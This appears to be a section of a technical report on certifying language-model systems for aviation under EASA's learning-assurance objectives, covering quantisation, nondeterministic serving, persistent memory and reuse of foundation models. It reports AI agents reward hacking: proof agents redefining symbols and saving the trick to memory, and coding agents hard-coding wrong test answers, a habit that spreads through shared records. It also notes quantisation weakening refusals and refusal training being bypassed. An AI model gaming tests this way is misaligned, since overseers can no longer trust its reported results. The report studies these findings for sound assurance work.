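Conversion can change a model even when it looks like simple copying. Cima and colleagues point out that two software frameworks may handle edge cases differently or use different defaults for the same operation. They describe stronger and weaker evidence that a conversion worked. The strongest is that both versions give identical outputs for every possible input. Weaker evidence is that the outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε, or that they stay close on average over the inputs expected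 in operation.

For a landing camera, a limit of ε on every input makes it possible to bound the converted network's error without labelling more images. If the trained network always places runway corners within 3 pixels of their true positions, and the converted network always stays within half a pixel of the trained one, then the converted network always places the corners within 3.5 pixels of their true positions.

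Where no such proof is possible, Cima and colleagues suggest testing the converted model directly on the computer that will run it. This adds little work, because IMP-08 to IMP-10 already require the applicant to repeat the main tests there. EASA also waives IMP-07, the analysis of differences between platforms, if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on that computer.

### Which serving changes are harmless

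Under LM-06, a developer must return to learning process verification if an optimisation changes the model's behaviour. EASA's examples are pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. But its list of allowable optimisations includes fixed-point arithmetic, which usually involves quantisation too. A technique's name is therefore a poor guide to whether this requirement applies, and the applicant has to measure the effect and compare it with the tolerance.

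The table applies this rule to common ways of serving frontier models, meaning running them for users.

| Serving change | What it does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Processes several users' requests together | Harmless if rounding differences stay within tolerance |
| Mixed hardware | Runs one model on several kinds of processor | Repeat the platform checks and tests for each kind |
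| Speculative decoding | Has a small model draft tokens for the large one | Harmless in its exact form, otherwise LM-06 |
| Quantisation | Stores numbers with fewer bits | LM-06, unless the effect stays within tolerance |
| Routing between models | Chooses a model for each request | Not an optimisation; the router and every model need their own evidence |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Part of the design; test the model with the exact wording |
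| Safety filter | Blocks some inputs or outputs | A separate component with its own V, or its own W if it is a neural network |

Speculative decoding is less risky than it looks. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p > q, with probability proportional to p − q.

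Suppose the small model picks "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40%, while the large model would pick each half the time. The software keeps five-sixths of the "lefts" and changes the rest to "rights", so each makes up 50% of the output. Apart from rounding, the output follows the large model's probabilities exactly. A looser version that also keeps tokens that are close enough would change the model's behaviour.

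A safety filter can hide a change in the model behind it. If quantisation doubled the rate of harmful answers and the filter blocked 99% of them, users would notice little difference. The applicant should therefore test the model with and without the filter.

### Quantisation and safety behaviour

The simplest form of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With n bits, the step is the range of the weights divided by 2ⁿ − 1. For weights between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits, so a weight of 0.31 becomes about 0.314 at 8 bits and 0.267 at 4 bits. A 4-bit copy needs roughly a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original. Cima and colleagues warn that quantising a model after training "fundamentally changes" it.

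An applicant that checked only the quality of the answers could miss the change. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six small models and different number formats. In ten of them, text quality stayed the same, rose or fell only slightly, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose. In the 8-bit copies, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points.

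Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a similar split in a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The copy followed instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%), but went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the original.

The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, down from 45.0%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so this was not a clear improvement. In a separate test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when scored by an automated judge, and by more when labelled by humans.

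When Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average effect was close to zero, so the shifts depended on the particular pattern of rounding. Another popular 4-bit format shifted neither model. An applicant therefore cannot use safety tests of one 4-bit copy as evidence for another, even if both started from the same model.

Cima and colleagues suggest simulating the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it, then verifying the result. But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that this method tends to weaken safety behaviour, while results for quantising after training are mixed. Verifying the model after the simulated rounding still makes sense, because the tests can reveal any such weakening, provided that they cover refusals as well as accuracy.

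The three experiments used models with at most about seven billion parameters. The same review mentions evidence that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods, so the largest shifts may not carry over to frontier models. These shifts still justify treating 4-bit quantisation as falling under LM-06 until tests of the specific copy show otherwise.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

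Comparing two versions of a model is harder when even one version can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters. The software always picked the most probable token, which should have removed all randomness, but the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

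The main cause of this variation is batching. Software splits long sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, and this changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding determines which one the model outputs, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The usual explanation is that parallel processors finish their additions in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't happen when a language model runs, since repeating the same calculation on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

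*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of processors can also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early difference can alter everything that follows.

When Thinking Machines used the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55. After engineers improved one component, the requests took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the original 26, although the company had not put much effort into optimising the code.

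The extra time may be worth it for an applicant, because any difference between two deterministic runs means that something has changed. Without determinism, the tolerance has to be wide enough to ignore random differences, so the comparison can miss a small fault. Determinism might also add less time on an aircraft, because a computer that handles one request at a time has no varying batch size.

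### When serving goes wrong

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 without any change to the models' weights. Anthropic ran Claude on processors from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aimed for the same quality on all three.

On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

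The other two faults affected how tokens were chosen on the Google processors. From 25 August, a speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. New code also exposed a compiler bug in the operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

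In the W, IMP-04 is meant to catch faults in optimisation and compilation, while the misrouting was an integration failure. Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases, but its evaluations did not pick up the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Another possible reason is that the misrouting lowered average scores too little to detect. If misrouted answers were ten percentage points less accurate, the average score would fall by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. The standard error for a 500-question benchmark is about 1.8 points, so even the drop in the worst hour could be mistaken for chance variation. A test on separate servers might not be affected by the misrouting at all.

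Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on its production systems. Engineers could also feed the same text to a production server and a trusted reference version, then compare the next-token probabilities. The comparison would immediately reveal a missing top token if it included the batch sizes that triggered the bug. This is close to what IMP-06 requires. An aviation applicant would also have to control each change to the approved configuration, whereas Anthropic made several changes within a week.

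### Running a large model on board

Existing guidance covers FPGAs, which are chips with circuits that engineers can configure. EASA treats graphics processors separately because their tasks can interfere with each other in very complex ways and their timing can be unpredictable. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention new guidance for graphics processors.

Daedalean prefers FPGAs partly because makers of graphics processors treat technical manuals and lists of known faults as trade secrets. According to Cima and colleagues, the company could not get enough information even after signing the necessary agreements. Two processors sold as the same product may also differ in timing, because manufacturers disable faulty regions of each chip. And manufacturers replace their designs after a few years, while an aircraft can stay in service for decades.

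Daedalean's systems need 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera. That would be enough arithmetic for a model like DeepSeek-V3 to write at a readable speed. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or about 74 billion operations, so writing 20 tokens a second would take about 1.5 trillion operations per second. But reading a 1,000-token prompt would take at least 15 seconds, which is too slow for many cockpit uses.

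Memory is a more serious obstacle. All 671 billion parameters have to be available because different tokens use different ones. They take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or about 336 at 4 bits. An applicant would probably choose a much smaller model, quantise it heavily and return to LM-06, or use a server on the ground and depend on a data link.

The applicant also needs a worst-case execution time. A neural network that processes camera images does about the same amount of computation for each one, but a language model takes longer to write a longer answer. Engineers can cap the output length. At 20 tokens a second, a 100-token limit keeps the writing time to five seconds, but a reasoning model might reach that limit before it gives an answer.

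### How close is close enough

Equivalence is easy to define for the radio frequency reader, because two versions either return the same frequency or they don't. If they agree on every one of 60,000 independent transcripts, the applicant can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 20,000. Nobody has to annotate the transcripts, so a test of several million mainly requires computing time and enough recordings. Since both versions could make the same mistake, agreement only lets the applicant apply its existing evidence about the trained model to the running model.

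There is no agreed tolerance for differences in open-ended text. Engineers can measure differences in next-token probabilities for any model, but small differences add up. If two versions have a 0.1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, they will diverge somewhere in 63% of 1,000-token answers. Keeping that share below 1% would require a chance of about one in 100,000 per token. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", but a missing "not" could be fatal.

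The applicant could instead compare rates of behaviour, which can stay almost the same even when the wording changes a lot. Only 7% to 35% of the replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes in verdict mostly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

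To establish equivalence, Kaya required the 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie within five percentage points of zero. That limit is reasonable for research, but it could allow a rate of harmful answers to rise from 1% to nearly 6%. A tighter limit takes far more testing. If verdicts change on 10% of prompts, equally in both directions, a five-point limit takes about 110 prompts and a 0.1-point limit takes about 270,000.

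This half of the W therefore transfers well to narrow uses of a frontier model. For a general assistant, a developer can use the same methods to detect that a new version behaves differently. But to decide whether the difference is acceptable, the developer needs a separate tolerance for each behaviour that matters, and setting those tolerances requires knowing what people will use the model for.

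## Frozen models, in-context learning and persistent memory

After comparing the running model with the trained one, an applicant also has to show that the running model will not change. Under EASA's means of compliance for LM-02, the applicant confirms that the system is not capable of online learning, which means continuing to learn in service. Issue 02 does not cover online learning, and for now EASA will not accept applications that include it.

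A language model with fixed weights appears to comply, but it can learn a new task from examples in a conversation, and the product around it can save notes for the next conversation.

### Two meanings of learning

EASA kept the ban on online learning in its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07. In comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that learning has to take place offline and that developers introduce model updates through controlled, documented changes. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention online learning. It does add reinforcement learning, but this does not imply that EASA has relaxed the ban, because a model can learn that way in a simulator and then stay fixed.

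"Learning" can mean a change in a model's weights, or a lasting change in its behaviour caused by experience. For a runway detector, the two are equivalent. Its output is y = f(w, x), where w is the weights and x is the image, so with fixed weights it produces the same output for the same image on every flight. A language model's output is closer to y = f(w, c, x), where x is the current request and c is the context, which can change even when w is frozen. The context is everything else the model receives with the request, such as standing instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and saved notes.

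EASA's ban makes most sense as a way to prevent uncontrolled changes in behaviour. A weight change that altered no output would be harmless. EASA also wants operators to monitor systems in service for deviations in performance, which suggests that it cares about more than fixed weights. The W-shaped process produces evidence about a system in a particular state, and that evidence loses its value if experience changes that state.

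Some aviation systems already store state. Daedalean's landing aid smooths its position estimate over successive frames, and flight management computers store routes. Engineers can accept stored state in these systems because requirements define what is stored and how each value affects the output. No such requirements define what a paragraph of free text in a language model's context may contain or how it affects the output.

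### How a frozen model learns from its context

If a prompt pairs a few radio messages with invented codes, a capable model can often give the right code for the next message, even though the codes appear nowhere in its training data. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, and the model loses the ability once the examples are removed from the prompt.

One theory is that the model runs something like a training algorithm while it reads. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on regression tasks. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The trained networks approximated gradient descent, the method optimisers use to adjust weights during training.

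Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a related result for a much wider class of networks. In a transformer block, an attention layer combines information from the context with the current token, and a small network with weights W processes the result. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context and a′ its output with it. The smallest weight change that has the same effect as the context is

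ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose W = (2, 1), and the context moves the attention output from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The next value then rises from 4 to 7. The formula gives ΔW = (0.6, 1.2), and the altered weights (2.6, 2.2) also turn the original (1, 2) into 7. The computer never calculates ΔW, which only describes the context's effect. In a ten-layer transformer, the calculation with the context and the calculation with altered weights agreed to within about 10⁻⁶. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the designs of Llama and Gemma, two families of open models.

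The link between in-context learning and gradient descent is disputed. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that earlier experiments used models trained specifically for in-context learning, and that the theory relied on hand-built weights unlike those of real language models. In LLaMa-7B, which was trained on ordinary text, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the outputs in different ways and differed in how sensitive they were to the order of examples. The paper calls the equivalence an open hypothesis.

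This objection does not affect the formula above, which guarantees only that some weight change would have the same effect as the context, not that gradient descent would have chosen it. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on a suitable loss. Their stronger evidence comes from regression tasks, where the implied updates reduced test error in much the same way as actual fine-tuning.

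Not every prompt counts as online learning. The weight change a context implies depends on the request. If another request moves the attention output from (2, 1) to (2, 3), the correct value is again 7, but the weights calculated for the earlier request would give 7.4. Dherin and colleagues could approximate a context with one fixed weight change, but they tested this only in a single-layer model. The formula matters for certification because it shows that a context can have the same effect as a weight change, though the effect lasts only if something stores the context.

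### How agents remember

Persistent memory keeps part of the context after a session ends. The model, or a program that condenses the transcript, writes down facts, user preferences or methods that worked, and software stores this text outside the model. The software adds the text to the context at the start of a later session, or when a search finds a note relevant to the current request. The model then processes it like any other input.

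The context in one session therefore depends on what happened in earlier ones, just as weights during training depend on earlier examples. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem while leaving its text the same. It saved the trick to its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

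The table applies both meanings of learning to six designs.

| Design | Do the weights change? | Does experience change later behaviour? | Does the original test evidence still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | No | No | Yes, if the tests used the same wording |
| Long conversation | No | Until the conversation ends | Yes, for conversations like those in the tests |
| Retrieval from a controlled manual | No | No, unless someone issues a new edition | Yes, for the tested edition |
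| Self-written notes | No | As long as the notes remain | Only if the tests covered such notes |
| Memory shared among agents | No | Yes, including in agents that had no part in the experience | Only if the tests covered the whole group |
| Weight updates during use | Yes | Yes | No |

If LM-02 is read as a rule about weights, it excludes only the last design. Researchers are already working on such models. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) compares standard transformers with "plastic" ones, whose weights keep changing as they process their input. But notes a model writes for itself and shared memory can cause the same loss of evidence even when the weights don't change. EASA also calls online learning "continual or adaptive learning", so an assessor could reasonably apply the ban to these forms of memory too. An applicant should agree on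 the interpretation with EASA before designing a memory.

Suppose the radio frequency reader saved a note whenever a pilot accepted its suggestion, and favoured that frequency the next time. If the reader is wrong once in 10,000 messages and pilots miss one error in 100, one message in a million leaves a false note. At 200 messages a day per aircraft, a fleet of 500 would produce about 37 false notes a year. Each false note would mislead one aircraft if every aircraft had its own memory, but with a shared memory it could mislead all 500, and the aircraft would no longer fail independently.

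### The same weights, different behaviour

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much a shared record can change the behaviour of models with fixed weights. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating usually meant writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

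When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An applicant that tested only lone agents would have underestimated the cheating rate in the exposed teams by a factor of about 13.

Those figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Susceptibility therefore depends heavily on the model, so an applicant would need to test its own model.

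A cheat in the record shows agents a method that works, and the label suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid found signs that both matter. Of the 68 single agents that saw no cheat but read one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without that sentence. A fixed prompt is therefore safe only in the exact wording the applicant tested.

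The evidence that the change lasts is more mixed. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily explain that 7-point gap.

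Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Ordinary notes may therefore pass on less of a bad habit than a full conversation does. Notes that preserve the cheat itself could be worse. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt at the same problem, 72 of 84 copied it. The DeepMind agent's saved trick was closer to this than to a general summary. The percentages do not transfer to a cockpit, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But they are enough to show that a model's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed.

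### Keeping the test evidence valid

Clearing memory after each task best preserves the original evidence, because every task then starts from the state the applicant tested. The applicant has to clear shared files and saved summaries as well as the conversation. Accident investigators may need a copy, but the model must not be able to read it. Clearing memory between tasks does not prevent changes within a task. A virtual co-pilot may need to remember a whole flight, so its tests would have to include conversations that last for hours.

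Restricting what the system can store also works if the restrictions are tight. A frequency reader could store the current sector, the phase of flight and the language in three fields, and a conventional program could reject any other value. With 50 sectors, eight phases and two languages, engineers can add all 800 possible memories to the ODD and test each one, so the original evidence still applies when the values change. A free-text note of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to test.

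A limit on length would not be enough, because even one line can change behaviour. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That line helped, but a bad one could presumably do as much harm.

Screening free text before saving it is weaker. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated, because the rejected code stayed in the record. A screening program should therefore delete what it rejects, though Vaid leaves it to future research whether deletion stops the spread. Timing also matters, because after a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

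An applicant could also treat the memory as a configuration item, with a version number, a cryptographic hash and a formal approval for each change. The original tests would remain valid for the version they used, but a new version would need new evidence. EASA lists configuration control among the evidence for AI assurance. Aircraft operators manage navigation databases in a similar way, usually updating them every 28 days.

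Retesting can be practical for a narrow function. As before, 60,000 messages without an error support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 20,000. If the operator approves a new memory every day, it makes that claim 365 times a year. To keep the chance of any misleading pass during the year below 5%, each test needs about 178,000 messages. The operator can reuse the same annotated set, as long as nobody uses the results to decide what goes into the memory.

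The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise such changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the agreed method.

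For the frequency reader, a plan might allow new airports in the memory if the updated system passes a fixed test, and require the operator to restore the previous version if it fails. A plan could also cover retrained weights, including a supplier's updates to a hosted model. In the comments that Halldale quotes, EASA accepts controlled offline updates but does not say whether it would approve them in advance.

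A change control plan sets out how the manufacturer will replace the original test evidence after a change, rather than keeping that evidence valid. It works only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, so it does not cover the changes an agent makes by writing its own free-text notes. The operator could hold back each note until the system passes the agreed tests with it, which would make the notes a controlled manual, but a general assistant has no agreed tests that would show whether a new note is safe.

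## Building safety-critical systems on third-party foundation models

An operator can hold back a model's notes until they pass a test, but it may not have the same control over the model itself. Few aviation companies will train a frontier model. Most will download one or pay for access, so the supplier will hold most of the evidence about its training. EASA's reuse rules in Issue 02 let the applicant rely on the supplier's documents for much of this evidence, but this works only if the supplier has the right documents and shares them.

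### What EASA asks about a reused model

The applicant starts with an impact assessment under EASA's RU-01, which compares functions and ODDs. The assessment also covers performance, technical documentation, licence terms and the assurance level that the new use requires, and a problem with any of these can end a project early. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3, for example, forbids activities that risk death or injury, including the operation of transportation technologies. A frequency reader built on that model could fail the assessment before anyone tests it.

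RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the requirements and architecture of the AI/ML constituent. Under RU-03, the applicant analyses the functions it will not use and prepares to deactivate them.

EASA divides off-the-shelf models into two categories. The applicant still has to convert a category 1 model to run on the target computer. A category 2 model comes with a running version, such as a software library, that has already been verified on a target computer. EASA calls retraining a model for a new task "transfer learning" and applies almost every objective again when the applicant does this.

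| Objectives | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and deactivation (RU-02, RU-03) | Apply | Apply | Apply to the original model |
| Data management (DM-01 to DM-07) | Test set only | Test set only | All data sets |
| Training requirements (LM-02) | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply |
| Training evidence (LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11) | Supplier's documents first | Supplier's documents first | Apply |
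| Verification of the trained model (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15) | Apply | Do not apply | Apply |
| Conversion (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Apply | Do not apply | Apply |
| Verification of the running model (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Two of the exemptions for off-the-shelf models are hard to justify for a language model. The first is from LM-02, which includes confirming that the system cannot learn in service. Without it, the applicant has no specific objective under which to examine the model's memory. The second is from DM-06, on the independence of data sets, which does not apply because the applicant manages only a test set. But benchmark contamination is hardest to rule out when someone else chose the training data. An assessor would have to rely on the means of compliance for DM-07, which still call for separate test data in safety-related uses.

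The rules also discourage fine-tuning. An applicant that adapts a model through its prompt can rely on the supplier's documents, but one that fine-tunes it on 10,000 radio transcripts must meet LM-01 to LM-15. This is reasonable for the fine-tuning, since the data set is small and the applicant can repeat the training. EASA does not explain whether the same objectives also apply to the original pretraining. If they do, hardly anyone could fine-tune a frontier model for aviation. Otherwise, the original model could enter the system with less training evidence than an unmodified one would need. EASA had a simpler case in mind, in which engineers freeze an image network's early layers, which detect edges and colours, and retrain only the last ones.

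### What each kind of access allows

When the supplier's documents are insufficient, the applicant is left responsible for the seven objectives on training evidence, even though it did not train the model. Its options then depend on the access it has.

| Objective | Closed model behind an interface | Open weights | Open weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment (LM-03) | No independent evidence | No independent evidence | Inspect the code, but not the original hardware |
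| Generalisation bounds (LM-04) | Calculate a bound from tests | Calculate a bound from tests | Calculate a compression bound as well |
| Training records (LM-05) | No independent evidence | No independent evidence | Read the logs, if the developer published them |
| Optimisation (LM-06) | Cannot see the supplier's changes | Control later conversions | Control later conversions and inspect earlier ones |
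| Bias and variance (LM-07, LM-08) | Cannot measure training error | Cannot measure training error | Measure training error, but variance requires retraining |
| Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | Cannot retrain | Cannot repeat the original training | Retrain if affordable |

Open weights help more with the later objectives than with these seven. The applicant can identify the exact version by its hash, run it on the target computer and use the model's internal calculations to search for adversarial inputs. If the training data is also available, the applicant can check it for test items. The Allen Institute for AI has published the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, so developers can offer this access. But these models are much smaller than the largest frontier models, and repeating even a modest pretraining run costs far more than most avionics suppliers would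 want to spend.

EASA allows applicants to produce missing records by reverse engineering when they move an existing model to a higher assurance level, but this can't replace the supplier's training records. Engineers can recover much of ordinary software's design by reading the code, but they can't recover a training corpus from a model's weights or find out how a different random seed would have changed the model's behaviour.

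Medical device makers face a similar problem with what IEC 62304, their software standard, calls "software of unknown provenance". The standard requires them to specify what they need such software to do and, for the more safety-critical classes, to check published lists of known faults for any that could cause harm. This is more practical than reconstructing the supplier's work, but it depends on useful fault lists. Engineers who know that a library fails on files above a certain size can avoid such files, but knowing that a language model sometimes invents references does not let them predict when it will.

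### What the AI Act obliges suppliers to provide

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build those models into their own systems. The documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the means of integrating it. Where applicable, it must also cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated the data.

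This information would help with RU-01, RU-02 and the definition of the ODD. It would do little for the seven objectives on training evidence, because the minimum list does not include learning curves, repeated runs or estimates of variance. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the more detailed technical documentation that providers keep for them, but the Act does not entitle builders to see it. The Act also protects trade secrets, so a builder may get only a short description of the data.

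Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. An applicant may therefore have full access to a model's weights but no right to further documents.

Standard Intelligence's compliance guide, *GPAI integration*, reaches a similar conclusion about the Act's own data requirements for high-risk systems. It argues that builders cannot meet those requirements for pretraining because they cannot inspect, audit or reproduce a general-purpose model's training data. This is right for closed models and most open-weight ones, but too broad for models with a published corpus. For other models, the applicant would have to negotiate access to the data by contract or persuade EASA to accept different evidence.

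### Whether a hosted model is off the shelf at all

A model that runs on the supplier's servers does not fit either of EASA's categories well. The applicant cannot convert it, which rules out category 1. Category 2 is closer, since the supplier provides a running version, but EASA's example is a library that the applicant can install and keep. With a hosted model, the supplier can change the processors, the number format or the routing without delivering anything new. Such changes can affect answers even when the weights stay the same, as happened when Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025.

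If EASA accepted hosted models as category 2, the applicant would not have to verify the trained model but would still have to test the running one under IMP-06 to IMP-11. Those tests would be valid only for the configuration tested. The supplier could solve this by agreeing in the contract to keep a frozen version on identified hardware and give advance notice of every change, which would be much like giving the applicant a private copy.

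Availability sets another limit. A service that is available 99.9% of the time, with outages averaging an hour, fails about once in 1,000 hours, before counting failures of the data link. That rate of 10⁻³ per hour is permitted for a minor failure condition, so the crew must be able to manage easily without the service.

### What deactivation could mean

Conventional aircraft software may contain code for options that a particular aircraft lacks. The applicant can leave this code in place if it shows that the code will not run by accident, for instance because a configuration setting blocks the only path to it. Engineers cannot switch off a language model's ability to write poetry in the same way, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Nobody has a complete list of those abilities, either. RU-03 therefore cannot apply literally, but applicants can approximate it in several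 ways.

| Method | What it does | How lasting it is |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline some requests | Rewording can get round it, and a short fine-tuning run can remove it |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to perform badly on chosen subjects | Further training often restores the ability, and so can quantisation |
| Output filter | Blocks unwanted answers outside the model | Lasts while the filter is in place, but the ability remains |
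| Distillation | Trains a small model on a large one's answers for a single task | Abilities the small model never acquired are harder to restore, but it can copy the large model's mistakes |

Of these, refusal training is the weakest form of deactivation, because it changes how the model usually responds but leaves the knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, but researchers have often recovered it with a little training on related text. *Deep Ignorance* offers better evidence for leaving the material out of pretraining, but an applicant buying a finished model cannot do that.

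For a narrow task, restricting the output may be enough. Civil aviation's VHF voice band has 2,280 channels at the narrowest spacing. If a conventional program allows the frequency reader to output only one of those channels or "none", each answer carries at most about 11 bits (log₂ 2,281). The model may still be able to write unrelated or harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, but that text can't reach the pilot. The restriction would still work if someone tampered with the model's refusals. The model could still output a wrong frequency, but that risk is part of the function the applicant wants to use.

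The same idea could work for some maintenance tasks. A model could choose a numbered procedure from the approved manual instead of writing instructions, and a conventional program could display the original text. This would prevent the model from inventing a torque setting, though it might still choose the wrong procedure. There is no such simple restriction for an assistant that has to explain or discuss a fault, because it needs to write free text.

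With distillation, the applicant could use the frontier model only on the ground, to label 20,000 radio transcripts, and then train a small network on those labels. Checking every label at three minutes each would take about 1,000 hours. The small network would then go through the whole W-shaped process, and the frontier model would never be part of the aircraft. The small network would be less general, but the frequency reader does not need that generality, and engineers can retrain, bound and test a small network thoroughly.

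### First projects in aviation and car making

Airlines and manufacturers have begun with jobs on the ground. Lufthansa Group worked with EASA on an "Investigation of an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant" under an innovation partnership contract. EASA (2025) scheduled a presentation of the project at its AI Days conference that August, and one of the presenters, Martin Ricklin, was also due to join a panel on AI tools within approved aviation organisations. EASA slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, list troubleshooting support under aircraft maintenance. The panel's topic and the slides suggest that EASA regards such an assistant as a tool for staff rather than equipment on an aircraft. If so, the main regulatory question is whether it needs tool qualification.

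According to *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?* in Computer & Automation, Lufthansa's IT subsidiary, Lufthansa Industry Solutions, had TÜV SÜD and Calvin Risk assess its AI Maintenance Assistant for compliance with the AI Act. A favourable result would be useful to customers, but it would not replace the evidence needed for EASA's learning assurance objectives.

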